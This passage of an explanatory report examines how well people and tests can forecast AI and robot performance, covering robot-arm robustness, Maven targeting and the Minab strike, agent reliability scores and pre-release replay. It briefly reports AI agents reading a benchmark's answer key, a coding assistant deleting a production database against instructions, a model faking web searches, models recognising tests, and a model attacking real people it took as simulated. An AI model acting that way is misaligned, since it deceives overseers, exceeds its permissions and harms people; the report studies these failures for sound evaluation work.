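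The volunteers' written reasons suggest why. Many assumed that the model would repeat its answer, which works well for a near-paraphrase. When the altered question introduced a new condition, GPT-4's explanation often did not address it, and the score on overturned assumptions rose only to 40% with explanations. Operators could face the same difficulty with a robot, since an explanation of why it succeeded in clear air may not cover fog. Some explanations included a plausible detail that persuaded a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

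Hong and Roth tried replacing the volunteers in such experiments with a language model, which would be cheaper, but the model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time.

Practice with feedback seems a more promising way to improve forecasts, but these experiments offer little evidence that it works. Everyone in Popowski and colleagues' experiment practised, so there was no comparison group without practice. More than 50 participants described adding factors to a simple theory after it failed on practice questions. Several of the resulting theories were lists of factors, such as views, dates and politics, with no indication of how they combined. Such theories are hard to disprove and of little use for prediction. Some of Schuff and colleagues' participants could type in their own sentences and see the program's output. They did not predict significantly better than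 the others, and about a fifth of them never used the option.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) compared different kinds of practice for 39 people learning to predict the routes of two simulated robots on small grids. One robot was a taxi that had to deliver a package while weighing driving through mud against taking a longer route. Participants watched it drive, drew the route they expected on a new map, and saw the correct route if they were wrong. One group also had to explain their reasoning, and another had to correct a common mistake made by earlier learners.

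Neither addition significantly improved predictions, either immediately afterwards or a day later, when 30 of the participants returned. The two groups given an addition improved slightly overnight, while the group with ordinary practice got slightly worse, but only 8 to 12 people returned in each group, so these differences may be due to chance. Participants who tried to work out what the robot was trading off, such as mud against distance, generally predicted better than those who copied the routes they had seen, which may be Narayan's more useful finding. Here too, everyone received feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much the feedback itself helped.

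### Trained operators

None of these experiments scored forecasts by trained operators of robots, vehicles or weapons. Nearly all the participants were volunteers or online workers looking at a screen, and most had known the system for less than an hour. Sheidlower and colleagues did have passers-by in a university lobby watch a real robot arm try to put cans of soup on a shelf, but they asked people what information would help them judge the robot and did not ask them to predict its next attempt. A defence ministry or a hospital therefore cannot use these results to estimate how accurate its own staff would be.

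Trained staff may do better. Popowski and colleagues cite a classic finding that chess experts can reconstruct a board after a brief look because they see familiar groups of pieces, while novices see each piece separately. A porter who has watched many deliveries might likewise come to recognize a wet ramp and a heavy load as a single familiar problem. The porter also knows the building, and the online participants had no comparable knowledge.

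But operators learn from experience only what happens often enough to notice. A few foggy runs on each surface would show them that the delivery robot copes far better on tarmac than on gravel. If its success rates were instead 95% and 90%, they would need several hundred runs on each surface to be reasonably sure that the rates differed, and few people could keep that count in their heads. A software update may then change the rates. Long experience could also make operators more confident without making them more accurate, as explanations did for Hong and Roth's volunteers.

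The scores in the table are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed in difficulty and only some of the scores are percentages of correct predictions.

| Study | What people predicted | Who predicted | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popowski and colleagues | Which of two posts an algorithm ranks higher, all three conditions met | About 250 online workers | 50% | 85% |
| Popowski and colleagues | The same, at least one condition not met | About 1,000 online workers | 50% | 54% |
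| Hong and Roth | GPT-4's yes-or-no answer to an altered question, without an explanation | 28 volunteers | 50% | 61.4% |
| Hong and Roth | The same, with an explanation | 28 volunteers | 50% | 63.4% |
| Sheidlower and colleagues | Whether a robot arm completes a household task, given its success rate | Online participants | 50% (about 66% for always predicting success) | 61.9% |
| Vafa and colleagues | Whether GPT-4 answers a question correctly, after seeing another answer | Online participants, beliefs estimated by BERT | Score of 0.50 | Score of 0.57 |
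| Karny and colleagues | How empathetic their own chatbot would be | 80 online participants | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.68, but predictions too high on average |

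## Whether measured performance carries over to new physical conditions

A system's tested success rate sometimes holds in a new place, and operators with no better information usually assume that it will. In experiments with robots and image recognisers, some changes that a person might not notice cut the rate by half, while others that look drastic barely alter it.

A rate can fail to carry over because the system relied on a cue that the new setting lacks, as the program in the coin game relied on the coin being at the right-hand end. Software that recognises military vehicles could fail in the same way. If every training picture of one type of tank comes from the same test range, a network can score well by recognising the range's soil, and testing it on more pictures from that range would not reveal the problem.

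A sensor can also produce different images of the same object. A radar image of a vehicle depends on how steeply the radar points down, because the angle changes the length of the shadow and which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measures the effect on networks that identify vehicles in such images, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The networks were right 83% to 89% of the time at the angles in their training data. When they were trained at a single angle and tested 15 degrees away from it, their accuracy averaged 57.9%.

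Training on both sides of the gap barely improved accuracy inside it. Networks trained only at 30 degrees were right 71.0% of the time at 45 degrees, and those trained at both 30 and 60 degrees were right 71.3% of the time. The total number of training images was fixed, so adding the second angle left fewer images of the first, and a larger collection might have helped. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that testing a system at the two ends of a permitted range covers the middle.

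Finally, two systems can earn the same score by relying on different cues, and a test in which all the cues are present won't reveal the difference. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a detailed simulation to test robot-arm policies trained on recordings of real robots. In dim light, two of the policies, π0 and π0-FAST, each succeeded in 70% of runs. In very bright light, π0-FAST succeeded in every run and π0 in none. The team generally made ten runs per task, so the tie in dim light may be a coincidence, but the difference in bright light is much too large to be chance.

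### The Air Force recogniser and Maven

A widely quoted failure of this kind involved an experimental target recogniser that the US Air Force tested. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test, which Air Force Times dates to 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had performed well on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. On images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but it rated its answers as 90% likely to be right.

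Simpson's account is weak as a measurement because he gave no number of images and no exact accuracy for the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change lowered accuracy. The program's confidence is more useful evidence. An operator who had used that 90% as the forecast for every image would have had a Brier score of about 0.61, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Simpson blamed the training data, which contained nothing that would have trained the program to lower its confidence when the view changed.

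According to Air Force Times, Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone video and satellite images, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The newspaper credits Pentagon data published in a 2024 Bloomberg report, presumably Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) cites on the programme's history.

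These numbers are out of date because they describe models at least two years old, in a programme whose software had already changed a great deal. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's later book, recounts that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia. The figures were also incomplete when published. Air Force Times gives no rate for human analysts in bad weather, so a reader cannot tell whether the machine lost more accuracy than people did. It also does not give the share of bad-weather images behind the 60%, so no commander could have recalculated the rate for a winter campaign.

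The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer accuracy rate. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025), the head of the agency that then ran Maven's image analysis says the time between an object appearing and being detected has fallen by 80%, which measures speed rather than accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think tank explainer, describes dramatic improvement since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but its evidence is that the system needs few people to process targets. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the same agency, considers the technology mature, but writes that its output must be validated "across sensors, conditions, and time" when used for targeting.

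The closest thing to a current figure is an estimate from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. He told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is not a test result and concerns different software from Maven's, but it suggests that conditions an enemy controls still greatly affect performance.

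Researchers outside the military programmes have begun to test whether performance carries over to new conditions. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) applies publicly available detectors, some with further training on civilian drone images, to newly collected military images that include small and partly hidden objects. However, the study merges tanks, army trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector could tell an army truck from a bus.

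### Robots under changed light, cameras and clutter

In experiments with robot arms, researchers can change one condition at a time. Yang and colleagues did this for two simple tasks, including putting a banana in a bowl. The table gives the success rates of three policies.

| Change to the scene | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Very bright light | 100% | 100% | 0% |
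| Moving shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Fixed camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Objects moved, 10 cm range | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved, 20 cm range | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Objects moved, 30 cm range | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |

The researchers' conclusion that the models were robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%, holds for π0.5, the strongest policy, and nearly holds for π0-FAST, but it clearly does not hold for π0. An operator therefore can't assume that one policy's robustness to lighting applies to another.

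Moving the wrist camera did more harm than moving the fixed one for all three policies. The wrist camera sits on the gripper and probably guides the last part of the grasp, so a small shift would make the policy misjudge where the object is relative to the fingers. An operator would probably notice if half the lights were off, but could more easily miss a knocked camera bracket, or might notice it and treat it as a maintenance matter rather than a new operating condition.

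The results for moved objects show that extending a trend is risky. π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time when objects were scattered over a 10 cm or 20 cm range, but only 62.5% of the time over 30 cm, probably because some objects were then at an awkward distance for the arm. A forecaster who had seen only the first two results might reasonably have predicted about 95% for 30 cm.

Changing the task can affect performance more than any of these. π0.5 succeeded in only 28% of runs across the benchmark's 120 tasks in ordinary simulated light. Using the success rate for the banana to predict performance on household chores in general would have produced a far larger error than ignoring the lighting.

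Clutter lowers success more consistently. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 irrelevant objects on the table, always leaving the target within reach and at least half visible. Success rates fell from 74.3% in the original scenes to 48.0% for the policy CogACT, from 71.1% to 47.0% for π0, and from 58.7% to 24.0% for SpatialVLA. Robots picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, or knocked into things on the way. Most of the drop came from the first few objects, and success rates were roughly stable beyond five.

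The team repeated the experiment with π0 on a real arm, using up to 16 extra objects, and success again declined as clutter increased, with small reversals. They scored clutter by the variation in colour, contrast and edge direction in two images, one from the robot's viewpoint and one from above. An operator could calculate this score before a run. But success declined at a different rate for each policy, so the score is useful for forecasting only after someone has measured how that policy's success changes with it. Further training on cluttered scenes raised the real arm's success rate from 47% to 65%, so the relationship would have to be measured again after such training.

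CogACT and π0 had almost the same average success rate in clutter, but they often succeeded in different scenes. At least one of the three policies succeeded in about 67% of scenes, but no single policy succeeded in more than 48%. Rasouli and colleagues attribute this to the policies' different weaknesses, such as reaching for the wrong object or fumbling the grasp. Some of the difference may be luck, since the same policy can succeed on one attempt at a scene and fail on the next.

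### What ten runs can rule out

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four policies on a cheap robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Each policy made ten attempts in normal room light, at about 520 lux, and ten more the next day at about 45 lux, with the lamps off and the windows screened. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light.

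The cameras had compensated for most of the change in lighting, so the result does not show that these policies work in the dark. Both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically, and the average brightness of the images fell by only 3% for the front camera and 19% for the wrist camera. Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked, so this explanation for the policies' performance is inferred, though the inference is strong. It may also help explain why lighting ranks among the most damaging changes in some simulated benchmarks, since a simulation can darken the image directly.

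The front camera's low-light images were closer in colour to the training images than its normal-light images were, even though the normal light had been set to the training level. If the robot's declared operating conditions had required at least 400 lux, they would have excluded the runs whose front-camera images were closest in colour to the training images. A limit on the camera's images would be closer to what the policy responds to.

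The trial also provides little evidence about any one policy, because ten attempts are too few. For ACT, the simplest of the four, the success rate was 10 points lower in low light, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45-point loss to a 29-point gain. The intervals for the others were about as wide, roughly 40 points either way. If a policy's true success rate had fallen from 70% to 40%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting the drop, so "no significant difference" was the likely result whether or not the light mattered. For all four policies together, the interval narrows to between a 23-point loss and a 19-point gain. Cowling calculates that an average loss of 20 points or more is unlikely (about a 2% probability), but a loss of 10 or more remains possible (19%).

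The noise was directly visible when the operator accidentally ran one low-light block twice, ten minutes apart, with the same policy and the same ten ball placements. Both blocks had seven successes, but the outcomes matched at only six placements, about what chance would produce. Knowing the first result at a placement would therefore have helped little in predicting the second. In a larger study on a similar arm, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) found that two tests of the same trained policy differed by an average of two successes in ten.

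That larger study also contains stronger evidence about light, almost in passing. Its main tests took place at roughly half the light level of the training demonstrations, and ACT, after training on 100 demonstrations, succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 80% to 97%, so the dimmer light can hardly have cost the policy more than 20 points, whatever its rate in full light. A high score in the new condition can settle more than a comparison between two middling ones. (Here too, automatic exposure may have done part of the work.)

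### Accuracy on the line

There is a more hopeful finding from image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many classifiers on an ordinary test set and on a second set from different conditions. The classifiers generally did worse on the second set, but by a regular amount. When the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%, the points lay close to a straight line. The pattern appeared in everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. If a is a classifier's ordinary accuracy and b its accuracy under the shift, both on that scale, then

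b ≈ m × a + c

with the same m and c for every classifier.

The three policies in the clutter experiment give a rough illustration, without the stretched scale. A line through the best and worst of them rises by about 1.5 points in clutter for each point in the original scenes. The line predicts that π0, which succeeded 71.1% of the time in the original scenes, should succeed about 43% of the time in clutter. Its actual rate was 47.0%, so the prediction was off by 4 points. Assuming that the original rate would carry over would have given an error of 24 points.

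Drawing the line requires existing test results from other systems in the new condition. An army that has tried five recognisers in snow could use the results to predict how well a sixth will perform there, but the line for snow would not help it predict performance in smoke. The finding also concerns averages, so an operator cannot use it to predict which images or runs will go wrong.

Scores in ordinary and new conditions do not always fall along a line. Miller and colleagues found much weaker relationships for some artificial distortions of photographs and for microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. π0 and π0-FAST had the same score in dim light but opposite scores in very bright light, so no line could predict both bright-light scores from the dim-light ones. A system with special training for the new condition may do better than the line predicts, and one that depends on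 an unusual cue may do much worse. An operator who has only the ordinary test score cannot tell whether a new system is one of these exceptions.

Sometimes only the ranking of the systems carries over. Yang and colleagues compared their simulated results with a separate ranking from tests on real robots, and the four policies that appeared in both were in the same order. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a match would happen by chance about one time in 24.

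### Why unlabelled data are not enough

On the first day in a new place, an operator may have thousands of camera images but no labels giving the correct answers. Software such as RoboART is designed to forecast performance from the images alone. The simplest method is to average the system's confidence scores, which would have given an accuracy estimate of 90% for the Air Force recogniser.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) showed that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work in general without assumptions about how the new setting differs from the old. For example, a recogniser might sort 1,000 photographs of trucks from a new region into 400 military and 600 civilian. Every answer could be right. But if the army has sold the 400 trucks to farmers who have not repainted them, the accuracy is 60%. The photographs,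 the recogniser's answers and its confidence are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both. That estimate will be at least 20 points out in one of them.

It is often reasonable to assume that things which look alike usually are alike, but the operator cannot confirm this from the photographs. If the assumption holds, and the new images resemble ones that somebody has already labelled, the operator can estimate accuracy by weighting the old results to match the new mix of images, as with the delivery robot's foggy season.

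Garg and colleagues' own method works much like RoboART, but sets its threshold on the system's confidence rather than on how unfamiliar the images are. Such methods can be accurate when confidence or familiarity is related to success in the same way as before. Operators can check whether this holds in a new place only with labeled data from that place.

Even a few labels would help distinguish the two worlds. If somebody checked who owned 20 of the trucks, chosen at random, all 20 answers would be right in the first world, while the chance of finding no error in the second would be 0.6²⁰, or about 4 in 100,000.

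### What can be forecast and what must be measured

Operators can reasonably forecast from past results when only the mix of familiar conditions has changed and the system, its software and its sensors are the same as when those results were recorded. The same is probably true of moderate changes in room light if the robot's cameras adjust themselves and the operator compares the new images with the training images rather than relying on a light meter. The evidence is weaker for any single policy, as π0's failures in bright light show. An operator can safely predict that a more cluttered table will lower the success rate, but not by how much, because the results for CogACT and SpatialVLA differ too much to estimate one policy's losses from another's.

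Operators need to measure performance again when the sensor, camera position, viewing angle or task changes. In these experiments, the effects of such changes were often large and differed between systems, and people had no obvious way of guessing them from the scene. Operators also need new measurements for distances beyond those tested and, the radar evidence suggests, for angles between two that were tested. They need separate measurements for bad weather, at least for recognisers that depend on a clear view.

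An operator has no experience or test results for conditions that nobody has thought of, such as the rush of requests during the power cut that affected Waymo, and a success rate measured under other conditions can't replace them.

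## Whether forecasts hold in information environments

An operator who moves a robot's camera knows it has moved and can repeat the trials. But a supplier may rename a database field, or redesign the web page that a software agent uses for prices, without telling the agent's operator.

Other people also write most of what an agent reads. Customers, colleagues and strangers send text that can affect what the agent does next. They usually don't mean to affect it, but a few may want it to fail.

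The agent changes its surroundings too. If it writes a wrong date into a customer's file, the error will look like any other entry when it reads the file again. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after long ones produced invented facts and hostile replies. They also cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An operator may not be able to restore a real database the way testers can restore a simulated one before running the agent again.

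An operator could calculate the delivery robot's overall success rate from its mix of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do this for a software agent, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, including ones its designers didn't list. They therefore measure how agents respond to particular changes and do not give a general failure rate.

### Fifteen agents, five attempts each

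Their study tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24.

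Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources that an operator can't see, such as rounding differences on busy servers. They scored how often the five attempts agreed:

consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

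The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made tools fail at random, with timeouts and server errors. And they changed data formats and names, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and a field called flight_number became flightNumber. For each kind of change,

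robustness = min(A₁ / A₀, 1)

where A₀ is the agent's ordinary success rate and A₁ its rate after the change. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives each agent's scores averaged over the two sets of tasks.

| Score (1 is best) | Lowest of 15 agents | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
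| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Calibration of stated confidence | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

An average consistency of 0.73 means that between 28% and 42% of tasks had mixed results, depending on how the attempts split. On those tasks, one successful trial run does not reliably predict the next result. With five attempts per task, the measure also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20, although it is meant to score 0.

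An agent can be consistent and still perform poorly. The weakest agent succeeded in only 16.7% of attempts but scored 0.80 for consistency, mostly because it kept failing at the same tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.1% and scored 0.71. Consistency also varied with the kind of work. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, a broader consistency score that also covers the steps taken and the computing used is 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other.

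The researchers' main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose steadily. Part of that contrast comes from the scales, because most agents already scored above 0.9 for handling tool faults and changed formats and had little room to improve.

### Rewording, faults and confidence

Rewording the instructions reduced performance more than tool faults did for all 15 agents. At the average rewording score, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on the original instructions would succeed about 69% of the time on reworded ones. Rewording reduced performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. In τ-bench, only a few sequences of actions make sense however the customer phrases the request, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

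However, the comparison depends on how severe each change was, and the faults were mild. One call in five ran into a fault, but according to the published code, the test software retried the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls failed permanently, so in a task with 20 calls, the agent had roughly a one in three chance of meeting any such failure. A long outage might do far more damage than a typo. Some rewordings may also have lost a detail of the task, since the only filter the paper describes removes stray formatting and very short versions.

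After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. Calibration has improved in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. The agent with the highest success rate, 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance. Its operator would know roughly how many answers were wrong but have little idea which ones. Even on τ-bench, discarding the least confident answers helped most models little more than discarding answers at random.

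The rating also comes too late to count as a forecast of the run. By the time the agent reports 40% confidence, it may already have issued the refund. An operator can use the rating to decide which results to check, but not which jobs to give the agent.

While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could reach the answers to the GAIA questions. The answer key was in a folder the agents could open, and many agents had gone straight to websites with copies of the questions and answers. Missing software had also made every task with an Excel file fail. The team fixed these problems, but readers could not have known from the earlier scores that some successes came from looking up the answer. As in the coin game, these successes depended on something that would be absent in real use.

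The tracker does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so its scores are weak evidence about the best current agents.

### A school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed a primary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that about 120 children were killed, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 deaths, most of them students. Senior US officials have confirmed that the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets, to choose what to attack in the campaign.

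Most of what is known about the cause comes from press reports. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times, the United States had classified the building as a naval facility before it became a school. The imagery was seven years old. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, and nobody updated the entry.

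Reports differ on the part AI played. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

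If the reports about the database are right, the operators could have predicted the missile's flight perfectly and still been wrong about what it would hit, because their record of the site was out of date. More weapon tests would not have revealed the error. A test of target-selection software would also have missed it if the answer key came from the same database, because selecting the school would have counted as correctly identifying a military site.

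If 1% of the buildings listed in a database change use each year, about 70 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong after seven years without a review, and nothing in the entries will show which. An operator who knows that an entry is seven years old can still lower the stated probability or refuse to act until someone has checked the entry again. Some targeting experts hope that automatically comparing entries with public maps could flag doubtful ones for human review. Such reviews take time, though, and The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

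### Inputs chosen to cause failure

The error at Minab seems to have arisen from neglect. But when somebody wants a system to fail, its past failure rate can become almost irrelevant to predicting whether it will.

Suppose an agent that handles a company's email always fails on one rare kind of message, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of those it ordinarily receives. Its ordinary failure rate is then 0.001%. An attacker who discovers that kind of message can choose to send only that kind, and the agent will fail on every message from the attacker. The agent fails more often only because the mix of messages has changed. Testing it on another million ordinary emails would make the 0.001% estimate more precise but wouldn't help predict what the attacker will send.

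An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator's forecast therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker makes, which the operator does not control. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their study, so a perfect score for tool faults shows that an agent copes with a broken tool, but not that it would cope with a false reply written to mislead it.

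Attack test results are usually better expressed as effort than as a rate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined. The time its experts needed to find a general method of getting round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. More skilled attackers might need less time, and once someone publishes a method, others can use it without having to find it themselves.

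An operator can make a firmer forecast by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent has no access to the payment system, no email can make it send money. That forecast holds even for messages nobody has imagined, provided the restriction has no gaps.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A chatbot developer has an advantage over a robot maker in forecasting behavior in ordinary use, because the previous model's logs contain a large sample of what people will ask the next one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such logs at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

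The researchers took conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind became the forecast. After release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after that model's release.

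OpenAI's usual tests reuse prompts that caused trouble before. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

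Part of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, which a forecaster could learn from old figures alone. A harder test is whether replay beats a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it did so on only 11 of the 20 kinds and was no better on average. It beat that forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half, but on only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently, but the developer does not know beforehand whether it will.

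The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

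Rates also changed after release. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI altered the model's standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation, but the variation would still affect an operator who relies on a release-day forecast.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agents' tools act on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The team had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session and a copy of the code from that time. When a judging model compared a real session with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without the extra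 information, the rate was only 11.6%.

Replay can also be harder for a model to recognise as a test than ordinary tests are. This matters because models that suspect a test may behave differently in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of standard test sessions as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

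Conversely, a forecast that a model will behave well towards real people can fail because the model mistakes them for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a test during which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

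Outsiders have no access to a company's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. A company that keeps records of its own agent's work could replay those instead, since they would be closer to its use than any public data.

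### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Replaying a million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from requests that had not yet produced any.

A model can give a different answer each time it receives the same request, so a request that it refuses today may have a small chance of getting a harmful answer tomorrow. The researchers estimated that chance for each request in a small test set, then looked at how it grew among the most dangerous requests. If Q(n) is the chance that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, they found that approximately

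−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that they fitted to the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by 0.75. The next two steps give 10⁻²·²⁵ and 10⁻¹·⁶⁹. In a service that receives 100,000 requests, the most dangerous one would therefore have about a 1 in 49 chance of a harmful answer, although a test of 1,000 requests might well have produced none.

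The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models that have since been replaced. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was about 50-fold (1.7 powers of ten). If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

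A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten may be good enough to decide whether a model needs more work before release. It is much less useful to an operator who has promised fewer than one serious failure a year, because a forecast of one failure a year would also be compatible with ten.

Developers also want to see what a rare failure looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods that generate realistic examples of a specified rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on those samples. For the rarest behaviours, finding those samples can take a lot of compute.

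Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that later requests will come from the same source as the test requests and that people trying to misuse the model will not adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal could find a successful request much earlier than the formula predicts.

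## How much testing a stated accuracy needs

A clean test record shows that a system probably fails rarely, but not that it never fails. How often it might still fail depends mainly on the number of test runs.

Suppose a delivery robot fails in 1% of its runs, and no run affects another. Each run has a 0.99 chance of succeeding, so the chance that n runs in a row succeed is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 runs that is 37%, so this robot would often get through a 100-run test without a failure. For 299 runs it is just under 5%. Testers who see 299 runs without a failure can conclude that either the robot fails in less than 1% of runs or they have seen something with less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

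Statisticians call the 1% a 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on how good such robots usually are.

For any other limit p on the failure rate, the number of clean runs is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

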